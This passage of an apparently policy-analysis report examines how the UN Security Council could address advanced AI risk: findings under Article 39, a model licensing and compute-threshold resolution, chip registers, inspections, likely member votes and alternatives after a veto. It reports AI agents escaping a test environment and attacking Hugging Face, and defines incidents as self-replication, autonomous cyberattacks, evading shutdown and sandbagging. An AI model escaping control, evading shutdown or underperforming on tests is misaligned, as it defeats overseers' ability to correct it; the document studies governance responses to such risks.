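Resolution 1540 does much less about the company that made the model. States must punish those who assist a group, but criminal law usually requires helpers to know what they are helping with. A developer that carelessly releases a model able to guide an amateur through building a weapon would probably escape punishment. A new resolution could add a duty to test models for that ability before release.

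| Case | Force under Article 51 | Finding under Article 39 | What the Council could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared training run | No, since nobody has attacked or is about to | Possible, but members would dispute the danger | Suspension, inspection, a chip embargo |
| System acting across borders | Very doubtful, even if the damage is severe | Possible, without naming an attacker | Orders to all states to isolate and shut down copies |
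| Group designing a biological weapon | Only if an attack has occurred or, on the wider view, is imminent, and the host will not or cannot act | Already made in 2004 | Duties on AI developers |

### A danger without a precedent

An opponent could object that no AI system has caused a catastrophe, so a finding would rest on speculation. Article 39 gives this objection some support because it requires the Council to determine the "existence" of a threat. Pakistan made a similar point in 2004 when it said that the danger of nuclear terrorism was real but not imminent.

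A threat, however, is a present danger of harm that has not yet happened. The Ebola finding rested partly on a forecast of unrest, and Resolution 1540 was preventive, since no terrorist had obtained a nuclear weapon. Pobjie adds that "international peace and security" is a general term whose meaning can change with technology to include dangers that the Charter's drafters did not foresee.

These precedents only partly answer the objection. Ebola had already killed thousands when the Council acted. The effects of nuclear weapons were well known, and a Japanese cult had killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. When the Council had less evidence, it used conditional wording, such as "may pose a risk" for AIDS, and made no finding. Leland Goodrich and Anne Simons, whom Pobjie cites, wrote in 1955 that the difference between a threat to the peace and a lesser danger is mainly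 one of "immediacy and seriousness". An AI catastrophe would clearly be serious, but how immediate the threat is remains disputed.

The estimates do not settle that dispute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions, with no past cases to check them against, so governments can reasonably disagree about whether they are alarming enough to act on.

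A finding could avoid much of this difficulty by starting from better-established dangers. The 2004 finding already supports treating misuse for biological weapons as a threat to the peace. States might also fight over AI. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are even partly right, fear of a rival's data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, the sort of threat governments had in mind in 1945. The Council would then have to decide only whether governments might attack one another because they believe machines will escape control, and not whether that belief is correct. The Council has preferred dangers that lead to violence, and this one would do so fairly directly.

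### A model resolution

A short resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could read as follows. An operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, and an H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia.

A Chapter VII resolution on AI could express grave concern that fear of advanced AI systems may lead states to attack one another, and determine that developing and using such systems without effective safeguards against misuse and loss of human control is a threat to the peace. It could then require all states to prohibit anyone, including their own agencies, from training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or modifying one with more than 10²³, without a national licence, and to license only developers that can test, secure and shut down the model. States would have to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s and send an updated register every 90 days to a committee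 of all Council members, supported by a panel of technical experts. They would also have to report to the committee, within 72 hours of learning of it, any incident in which an AI system copies itself, attacks a network or evades shutdown without human direction, or gives substantial help towards a biological weapon. States would have to give the committee's inspectors prompt access to any registered or suspected site. The panel could lower the training, modification and chip-cluster limits for up to 30 days while the committee considered a permanent change. If the Council listed a state, company or person for a serious breach of these duties, all states would have to stop supplying it with AI chips, chip-making equipment and computing services, but an accident reported on time would not count as a serious breach. The resolution would not authorise the use of force, and it would expire after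 three years unless the Council renewed it.

The finding uses the exact words of Article 39, "threat to the peace", because this has no drawback and avoids Pobjie's argument that the longer phrase may rest on Article 24. It is limited to AI systems without safeguards because a finding against AI in general would also cover medical and translation software. The reference to Chapter VII applies to all seven paragraphs.

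#### Licences and the threshold

Under Paragraph 1, the Council would reach private developers by having governments license them, much as Resolution 1540 leaves criminal law to governments. Unlike Resolution 1540, the paragraph also covers a state's own agencies, so a government could not escape the licensing requirement by moving a dangerous project from a company into its defence ministry. But the ministry would get its licence from its own government, which is a weak check unless inspectors can see the result.

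The figures come from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their stricter draft agreement bans training above 10²⁴ operations and requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models. Many of those models are already public, so nobody can recall them, but governments can try to stop large improvements to them.

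There is no agreed limit on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international limits, and the strict limits that some of them set range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A limit of 10²⁴ is low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about three times as much, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. A ban at that level would have stopped most leading developers. It is easier to defend as a threshold for licensing, though regulators would have to do a good deal of work on models that turn out to be harmless.

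Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, so they count operations instead. This measure becomes less useful over time, because they cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, four years after the Council set the limit, a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ operations what had originally required about 80 times as many. Paragraph 5 therefore lets the experts lower the limits at short notice. Scher and colleagues give the head of their technical body a similar 30-day power.

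#### Registers, incidents and inspectors

The 16-chip threshold in paragraph 2 follows from the training limit in paragraph 1. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and about four years to perform 10²⁴. An owner with fewer chips could therefore not break the training limit in any useful time. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to register.

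Paragraph 3 defines incidents by what the system does. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* describes a statement from 2024 that would ban certain behaviour outright, including autonomous replication, autonomous cyberattacks and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly in tests). Such a list does not go out of date as training gets cheaper. But people can observe the behaviour only once the system exists, so the list works better as a trigger for reporting than as a substitute for a licence. Delangue also asked the Council for stronger standards on disclosing incidents.

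Inspection would be the largest step beyond Resolution 1540, which gave its committee no inspectors. The Council ordered inspections in Iraq in 1991, but Iraq was a single state that had just lost a war. Governments would worry about losing commercial and military secrets. To address this, the draft by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors read code and data on site, under supervision, but forbid them to take away any storage device. It also suggests that inspectors be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

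#### The committee, sanctions and expiry

Committees of the Council normally decide by consensus, so any of the fifteen members could block a permanent change to the limits. For the same reason, paragraph 6 leaves sanctions to the Council itself, which needs only nine votes and no veto. Even creating the committee would be hard. Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency* reported that Latvia and Greece set up an informal group of experts on emerging threats in late 2026, and that Latvia's ambassador said the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI. An informal group can study the subject but cannot send inspectors.

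An embargo on chips could be unusually effective because few companies make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A country cut off from these suppliers could not easily replace them. The embargo would be much less effective against China, which makes some chips of its own, or the United States, whose companies design most of the leading ones.

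Taiwan also poses a legal difficulty. It is not a UN member, so it has made no promise under Article 25, and China would object to any text that treated it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's nuclear arrangements as a way round this. Taiwan is outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty but says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States. It could do the same for chips, but the Council would be relying on its cooperation.

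The first half of paragraph 7 puts into the text the assurance that the sponsors of Resolution 1540 gave only in speeches. The expiry date addresses the complaint that the Council should not make permanent law, but it means a permanent member could end the regime by vetoing its renewal. Without an expiry date, a permanent member could veto any attempt to end the regime.

### The same text in the Ebola style

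If the Council followed its Ebola resolution instead, it could keep a firm finding and replace almost everything else.

The Security Council could determine that the unprecedented pace of AI development without effective safeguards is a threat to international peace and security. It could then encourage States to consider licensing large training runs, call on States and AI companies to share information about large chip clusters and serious incidents, and urge States to admit independent experts and apply common testing standards. It could also request that the Secretary-General report every six months, and decide to keep the matter on its agenda.

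This version would impose no obligations on governments and would drop the embargo and the right to inspect. A state could keep its clusters secret without breaching any obligation, and the Council would have no committee to detect it. A government that stopped chip exports in response could not cite a binding Council decision to justify departing from its trade agreements.

The loss is greater for AI than it was for Ebola. Every country that sent doctors to Liberia helped, whatever the others did, but a developer that accepts limits on AI may fall behind one that does not. Scher and colleagues expect that under a voluntary register some owners would refuse to take part, and that China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. In 2014 the Council could also urge states to follow WHO's recommendations, but no comparable body issues them for AI training.

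It would still have some value. The Council could address companies directly, as it did airlines in 2014, and a finding under Article 39 would let it order measures later without making a new finding. Drafters could also try an intermediate version that leaves out Chapter VII but uses "decides" in the paragraphs on licences and reporting. Under Pobjie's reading of Article 24, those paragraphs would be binding. That version could not include the embargo, because sanctions require Chapter VII, and a government that disliked the duties could easily argue that they were not binding.

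### Hidden and scattered chips

Even the binding version would depend on finding the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into monitoring the facilities that states have declared, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are feasible. At a declared site, inspectors can install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared computation to check the result. If doubts remain, they can have the power cut off. Tracking new chips is manageable because so few factories make them. But Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and leave out sovereignty and commercial resistance, which would be the Council's main difficulty.

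They expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI searched public sources for large data centres and located sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Intelligence agencies could surely do better, but they would start with a large gap in the public record.

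Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just under that size, running at half its theoretical speed, could perform 10²⁴ operations in two to three days and 10²⁶ in about eight months. Satellites alone could therefore help to enforce a limit near the upper end of the proposed range, but not the limit in the model resolution. A cluster of 16 chips is about 600 times smaller than the smallest site they reliably detect. For anything below 10 megawatts, the Committee would depend on sales records, electricity bills and informers.

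A developer might also spread a training run over many small sites. Scher and colleagues count separate machines as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work on the same task, but an inspector would first have to discover the link. They propose restricting research into methods for distributing training this way, along with research that makes training cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how states could check compliance with research restrictions, because limits on computing alone would not stop progress through better data and algorithms. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers might work, since Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

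The model resolution does not cover research. A Council order requiring every government to ban a branch of computer science would be harder to justify and define than a licensing requirement for large machines. But with research unrestricted, the threshold would become less and less effective, and the Council would have to keep lowering it until it covered equipment that ordinary businesses own.

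### Coercion without a culprit

Sanctions are meant to change someone's behavior. An escaped AI system has no bank account to freeze, and its developer may want to stop it as much as everyone else does. The NYU Center on International Cooperation observes that the Council was designed for "identifiable actors, attributable conduct". Burci and Quirin raised the same doubt about Ebola.

The Council can give orders to governments and companies that have done nothing wrong. Resolution 1540 requires even law-abiding governments to guard their laboratories, and cloud companies can be ordered to close an account without being accused of anything. Such orders work by containing the danger. The Council needs a culprit only when someone refuses to comply, and the culprit is then whoever refused, such as a government that will not admit inspectors or a company that trains AI models without a licence.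 The Council has long experience of freezing the assets of named companies and people.

Punishing an honest accident would be a mistake. If the Council embargoed every state that reported an escaped system, governments would stop reporting, and other states would lose hours in which they could act. Paragraph 6 therefore protects a state or company that reports on time. A developer could abuse this protection by taking reckless risks and then promptly reporting the result, but the protection covers only the accident, so the Council could still list the developer for training without a licence.

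### Disputed evidence and a slow Council

A government accused of hiding a training run would deny it, and the evidence would often come from a rival's intelligence services. Many governments remember that in 2003 the United States presented the Council with evidence of Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist. A numerical limit would make a violation easier to prove, because the experts would have to show only that a run was too large, not that it was dangerous. Records of chip use and power consumption can establish whether a run exceeded the limit, while experts with full access to a model may still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

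The Council is also slow compared with the technology. It took a hundred days to agree on a COVID-19 ceasefire and five months to negotiate Resolution 1540. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given ability falls by about a quarter in a hundred days. A hidden run just above the threshold could be over within a week, before most delegations had received instructions. The Council would therefore have to adopt the rules before a dangerous run began and leave their daily operation to national regulators and the expert panel.

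An escaped system would leave the Council even less time to act. The Council could decide in advance that states must isolate any system the expert panel identifies, and the Council could cancel the isolation within a few days. Governments might resist giving experts that much power, though it would be limited to switching off computers.

### What force would require

A finding of a threat to the peace does not itself authorise force. The Council made such a finding for Ebola and authorised nothing. Before a state could lawfully bomb a data centre on the Council's authority, the Council would have to judge lesser measures inadequate under Article 42 and authorise force in a resolution, and a state would have to volunteer to carry it out.

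The Council could draft such an authorisation narrowly. The draft treaty's article on protective actions relies unconvincingly on self-defence, but some of its limits would be useful. It would require a public statement of which facilities are the target and when the operation will end, and it would forbid regime change and the seizure of territory. Without such limits, an authorisation could lead to a quarrel like the one that followed the 2011 intervention in Libya, when Russia and China complained that NATO had gone beyond protecting civilians.

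Even if the Council authorized force, the law of war would still limit attackers to military objectives. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that a data centre counts as civilian unless it contributes effectively to military action or is intended for such use. A commercial site training a dangerous model might not qualify as a military objective. If part of it served an army, the attackers would still have to weigh the harm to civilians who depended on the same machines, perhaps for hospital records or payments, and look for a less destructive method.

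Cutting the power supply or seizing the chips would often be such a method. Either would also be more useful than a missile strike to investigators trying to find out whether the model had already been copied elsewhere. If it had, destroying one building would achieve very little, and the Council would again have to ask every other state to search its own servers.

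## How Council members would vote on AI, and what remains after a veto

The Security Council discussed AI at five high-level meetings between July 2023 and November 2026 but adopted no resolution or presidential statement at any of them. It has not found that AI is a threat to the peace. Its members have never voted on a draft devoted to AI, so any forecast of their votes has to start from their speeches.

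### Five meetings without a text

| Meeting | Convened by | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Jack Clark of Anthropic; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University; Yann LeCun, then at Meta |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal; Yejin Choi of Stanford |
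| 23 September 2026 | France | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Speakers from technology companies, according to Latvia's plans |

The invited experts, who have no vote, disagreed about the danger. LeCun told members in 2024 that there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. Nine months later Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, said that AI might one day operate irreversibly outside anyone's control. He thought governments should plan for this even if the probability was small, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). By September 2026 he was calling the dangers "real and imminent",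 The Indian Express reported. The word "imminent" would matter to a government that shared the view Pakistan put forward in 2004, that a danger which was not imminent could not be a threat to the peace.

In September 2026 the Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment in July and attacked Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that another OpenAI agent had got into a government website. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio called for licensing of the most advanced models. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) adds that Altman wanted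 common standards for measuring what models can do, and that Amodei wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Governments could adopt all three proposals without a finding under Article 39.

The meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of AI development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Latvia's debate on conflict resolution two months later covered much more than AI. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, wanted developers to test models before release, independent experts to evaluate them and governments to share incident reports, according to Mixnews' *Быть на шаг впереди рисков* (2026). India, which was not on the Council, called misuse by terrorists a grave concern but wanted to deal with autonomous weapons under an existing treaty on conventional weapons, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India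 Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).

Council members have found it easier to agree on related subjects. In October 2024 they adopted a presidential statement on scientific developments in general. They were due to adopt another, on terrorism, on 11 September 2026 after reportedly tense talks, partly over its wording on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). If members struggle to agree on a few phrases about how terrorists use technology, they are a long way from a finding on the technology itself.

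Latvia and Greece followed Germany's example on the climate when they created their informal expert group on 23 October 2026, as El Balad's *لاتفيا تتولى غدا رئاسة مجلس الأمن للمرة الأولى* reports.

### Where the permanent members stand

The American position has changed most. In December 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the Council's meeting and said the United States was working to set rules for AI and organise a collective response. The Trump administration took office a month later, and in September 2025 its representative told the Council that "we totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said stood in the way of progress.

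In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the Council and similar bodies should be sharing best practices, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme". He also warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He has also called AI's risks a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*.

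China has been friendlier to international rules but has not offered to limit its own developers. In 2023 it said that AI must not become a "runaway horse", as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports. In 2025 it wanted governments to reach a consensus on global governance, and in 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also asked governments to give development and security equal importance. In July 2025 China proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, which suggests that it does not see the Council as the obvious place to deal with AI.

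Russia objects to the Security Council as the forum for AI, as it did for climate change. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said in September 2026 that Western states predominated in the Council and might use it to impose a self-interested approach, according to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. He wanted specialised bodies to deal with AI, with a UN mechanism on information security handling cyberattacks and a group of government experts in Geneva handling autonomous weapons. The Geneva group had agreed on a report by consensus earlier that month. Repkin did not oppose talks between states on AI and security, as long as they proceeded by consensus, but he said that each state decides for itself how to keep AI under human control.

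France has made the strongest case for the Council's involvement. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI must not develop faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks. He urged governments to write rules together within the UN (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). In The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, an unnamed European diplomat gave a reason closer to the Council's usual work, that algorithms interacting with one another might start a war.

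Britain agrees with France about the danger but is less specific about which forum should deal with it. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, asked for rigorous testing, transparency from companies and stronger defences. He said in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Britain was working towards a single set of global principles and standards. But he named Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, as the occasion for this. He also praised his AI Security Institute's close work with the United States, which Britain would be reluctant to put at risk.

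### Counting votes on two drafts

Suppose one Council member proposes a binding limit on training AI models, much like the one in the model resolution, and another proposes a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The ban would cover states and private groups, but it would not create inspectors or impose duties on AI companies.

The table shows how the fifteen members would most likely vote in 2026. The American vote against a training limit is based on a direct statement about rules of this kind. The other votes are inferences, some of them weak.

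| Member | Limit on training | Ban on AI-made biological weapons | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes (inferred) | Rejects global regulation; has promised to enforce the existing ban on biological weapons |
| Russia | No or abstention (inferred) | Yes or abstention (inferred) | Leaves control of AI to each state |
| China | No or abstention (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Favours rules, but has large developers to protect |
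| France | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Wants rules within the UN |
| United Kingdom | Yes or abstention (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Wants global standards and good relations with Washington |
| Denmark, Greece, Panama | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Panama called for an international regulatory framework, Greece for governing AI as the Council had nuclear weapons, and Denmark for curbs on misuse |
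| Latvia | Uncertain | Yes (inferred) | Wants testing, but says the Council does not intend to write global rules |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, Pakistan, Somalia | Uncertain | Yes (inferred) | Worry about AI in war or about rules and technology made by richer states |
| Bahrain, Colombia, Liberia | Uncertain | Yes (inferred) | No known position on either draft |

The American veto would block the limit on training, though the proposal might not even get the nine votes needed for the American "no" to count as a veto. If China, Russia and the United States all withhold support, nine of the other twelve members have to vote yes, and only four or five look likely to. The Congolese foreign minister told the September meeting that developing countries should not merely receive standards written by others, so it would be hard to win her support for a text negotiated mainly between Paris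 and London.

A change in the American position would not be enough to get a binding limit on AI through the Council. China and Russia have not had to state their position on one, because they know the United States would block it. China let the United States and Russia take the blame for blocking texts on climate change, and it can do the same on AI.

The ban on AI-made biological weapons has much better prospects. All five permanent members belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that already forbids states from developing such weapons by any method. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Even if China and Russia abstained, the other thirteen members could pass the ban comfortably.

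A resolution could still run into trouble during drafting. If the sponsors added a duty on companies to test their models, the United States might see it as the start of global regulation. Russia might try to revive its claim that the United States ran military biological laboratories in Ukraine. In November 2022 the Council rejected a Russian draft resolution for an inquiry into that claim. Only China voted with Russia.

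A ban that avoided these disputes would change little in law, since it would repeat the convention for states and Resolution 1540 for private groups. It would, however, extend the state prohibition to the few countries outside the convention, such as Israel. It would matter more as a precedent, because the Council would be linking AI to a threat to the peace in a binding text for the first time. The American delegation might therefore insist that the finding mention only the weapons.

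The likely vote counts change slightly on 1 January 2027, when Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia leave the Council and two states from the Western group and one each from Asia, Latin America and Africa replace them. Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia stay through 2027. The limit on training loses three likely supporters and faces the same veto. The permanent members and the five that stay could pass the weapons ban with ten votes even if every newcomer abstained. If China and Russia also abstained, the sponsors would need a vote from one newcomer.

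### Why a state can vote in its own case

Sponsors of a limit on AI could not disqualify the United States from voting by calling it a party to a dispute, because the duty of such a party to abstain does not extend to decisions under Chapter VII. The drafters excluded that chapter from the duty on purpose.

In the 1944 negotiations, the Soviet Union insisted that permanent members keep their vote even in their own disputes, while Britain and the United States leaned towards making them abstain. Churchill and Stalin accepted President Roosevelt's compromise at Yalta in February 1945. It required a permanent member to abstain when the Council recommended a peaceful settlement of its dispute, which risked only embarrassment, but let it vote when the Council might order sanctions or war against it. None of the three governments would have joined an organisation that could lawfully send armies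 against it without its agreement, and an attempt to do so would have meant a world war.

Britain and France followed the abstention rule in February 1946, when the Council discussed their troops in Syria and Lebanon. Members have since mostly ignored it. They seldom say which chapter of the Charter they are acting under, and they can describe a dispute as a "situation", to which the rule does not apply. On 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. Norway said that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained, but the veto stood.

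Suppose China complained that an American training run endangered it, and the United States denied this. That would be a dispute, so both would have to abstain from a vote under Chapter VI, and a resolution would need nine votes from the other thirteen members. According to the ICJ, the Council must first determine that the dispute exists and who the parties are, and the United States would try to block that step. Even if the resolution passed, it would only be a recommendation. To get an order, the sponsors would have to move to Chapter VII, where the United States could vote and use its veto.

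### An inquiry that nobody can enforce

The Council can investigate a danger under Article 34 without finding a threat to the peace. In June 1945 the great powers declared that the veto covers a decision to investigate, because an investigation may start a chain of events that ends in enforcement. They added that the veto applies to the preliminary question of whether a decision is procedural. The Soviet Union used this "double veto" in 1948 to stop an inquiry into the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia.

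There is one precedent for getting around a veto. In September 1959 Laos accused North Vietnam of sending troops across its border, and the Council voted, with the Soviet Union against, to create a sub-committee to examine statements on the matter and make inquiries. The Council's Italian president ruled that creating a sub-committee was a procedural matter, so the veto did not apply. The sub-committee went to Laos and reported that it could not clearly establish whether regular North Vietnamese troops had crossed.

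Nine members could try the same with an AI incident. The sub-committee could collect records from the victims, and Australia and Hugging Face would have good reasons to help, but it could not enter an OpenAI data centre without American consent. The precedent is also old, and a permanent member would surely contest the president's ruling.

Other bodies can do some of this work without a Council vote. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, created by the General Assembly in 2025, published an account of the Hugging Face attack before the September meeting. If someone used a biological weapon, the Secretary-General could send experts to investigate at any UN member's request, under a procedure from the 1980s. The UN used that procedure in 2013 to investigate chemical attacks in Syria, but its team needed the Syrian government's permission to enter.

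### The General Assembly's recommendations

The Assembly gave itself a larger role in November 1950, after the Soviet Union began to veto texts on the Korean War, by adopting the resolution known as Uniting for Peace. Under that resolution, if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression, the Assembly may take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session of the Assembly within 24 hours. The Council's request is procedural, so no veto applies. Eleven Council members voted to call a session on 27 February 2022, two days after Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Ukraine.

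The resolution lets the Assembly recommend armed force for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but not for a threat to the peace. A training run that states fear is at most a threat, so the Assembly could not recommend bombing a data centre, even on its own generous view of its powers.

The General Assembly could recommend that states stop selling chips to a particular country. In May 1951 it recommended an embargo on arms, oil and other strategic goods to China, which was fighting UN forces in Korea. Governments may ignore such a recommendation, since Article 25 of the UN Charter requires them to carry out only the Security Council's decisions. The ICJ confirmed in 1962 that only the Council can order coercive action. A recommendation also does not override trade agreements, because Article 103 gives priority only to obligations under the Charter, though many trade agreements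 have their own exceptions for national security.

Advanced chips come from so few suppliers that even a voluntary embargo could badly hurt its target if the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all followed it. But these suppliers could agree on export controls without the General Assembly, whose main contribution would be legitimacy. The Assembly could do little about a training run in the United States, because few governments would vote to cut off the country whose companies design the chips.

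The Assembly needs a two-thirds majority for recommendations on peace and security. It has passed general texts on AI by large majorities and adopted the first, an American draft on safe and trustworthy systems, by consensus in March 2024. Latvia's ambassador said that global rules for AI remain the Assembly's task, Yeni Şafak reported. States would be free to decline any rules the Assembly adopted.

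### Ten working days to explain a veto

In April 2022, at Liechtenstein's initiative, the General Assembly decided that its president must convene a debate within ten working days of any veto. The state that cast the veto may speak first but does not have to attend, and the Assembly does not have to adopt anything.

Russia faced such a debate in May 2024 after it vetoed the American and Japanese draft against nuclear weapons in orbit. The Assembly later adopted a non-binding resolution against placing such weapons in orbit. Russia's policy did not visibly change, but its diplomats had to defend the veto before governments that had not been involved in the original dispute.

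The procedure applies only after a veto. If a draft limit on AI training received only eight votes, or if its sponsors withdrew it, as happened to Germany's climate draft in 2020, no debate would follow. Supporters who can find nine votes therefore have a reason to force a vote even when they are sure of a veto. France feared in 2021 that such a defeat would set back the climate cause, and it may feel the same about AI.

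### What Washington and Beijing can settle between themselves

The United States and China host most of the leading AI developers, so an agreement between them would achieve much of what a Council resolution is meant to. Before the summit of 24 September 2026, their officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The United States announced the system the day after the summit, and the Center on International Cooperation describes it as a narrow deal. At the White House, President Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

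The channel is much weaker than any limit on training because neither government has to stop anything. It lets a government warn its rival that an AI system has escaped, or ask whether an intrusion was deliberate. Its most likely use is to prevent the war that the European diplomat feared, in which one side mistakes an accident for an attack. The telegraph links that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis had a similar purpose and did not reduce either side's nuclear arsenal.

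The most plausible route to a Council resolution on AI is for the powers that could block it to agree on its terms first, as they did with earlier nuclear rules. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1967, and most of the world eventually joined. In 2015 the permanent members, Germany and the European Union agreed with Iran to restrict its nuclear programme, and the Council endorsed the agreement six days later. A resolution on AI reached this way would be partly a formality. But a bilateral agreement binds only the two governments that make it, so they might still want the Council to extend its terms to everyone else.

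Trump's other statements make a deal of that size unlikely in the near future. He told the Assembly that his country was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. A government that believes it is winning has little reason to accept a limit, and Chinese officials would hesitate to accept one that preserved an American lead.

### Kosovo, Iraq and the claim that deadlock frees states

Some people draw the more dangerous conclusion that states may act alone if a veto stops the Council from dealing with a deadly threat. Lawyers usually test this claim against two wars that began without clear approval from the Council.

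In 1998 Serbian forces were driving Albanians from their homes in Kosovo, then a province of Yugoslavia. The Council adopted resolutions under Chapter VII, and in September it found a threat to peace and security in the region. It did not authorise force, and Russia made clear that it would veto any resolution that did. NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999 and continued for 78 days.

Britain told the Council that NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia was lawful as an exceptional measure to prevent an "overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe". Belgium made the fullest legal case before the ICJ, where Yugoslavia had sued ten NATO members. It argued that the Charter forbids force against a state's territorial integrity or political independence, and that an operation to rescue people threatened neither. It also relied on the Council's earlier findings and on a state of necessity. Most other NATO governments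 gave political reasons and avoided any general doctrine. Germany's foreign minister said that NATO's decision must not become a precedent.

Yugoslavia, Russia and China replied that Article 2(4) bans force even when the motive is good. They pointed out that Article 53 forbids regional organisations from taking enforcement action without the Council's authorisation. On 26 March the Council rejected, by twelve votes to three, a Russian draft demanding an end to the bombing. NATO's supporters have treated this vote as approval, but the Council had only declined to condemn the operation, and five of the twelve votes against the draft came from NATO members. In June, after the fighting, the Council authorised an international force for Kosovo without endorsing the earlier bombing.

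The ICJ dismissed the cases against the United States and Spain in 1999 and the other eight in 2004, each time for lack of jurisdiction. An independent commission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone concluded in 2000 that the intervention was illegal but legitimate. At a summit in Havana the same year, developing countries rejected the supposed right of humanitarian intervention. In 2005 all UN members accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide and similar crimes, and agreed that any collective use of force for this purpose would go through the Security Council, which is hard to reconcile with a right to bypass it.

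When they invaded Iraq in March 2003, by contrast, the United States, Britain and Australia claimed that the Council had already given permission. In 1990 it had authorised "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace in the area. In 1991 it made the ceasefire conditional on Iraqi disarmament, and in November 2002 it decided in Resolution 1441 that Iraq was in material breach and had a final opportunity to comply. The three governments argued that the breach revived the 1990 permission, and that no new decision was necessary because Resolution 1441 required members only to "consider" any further breach.

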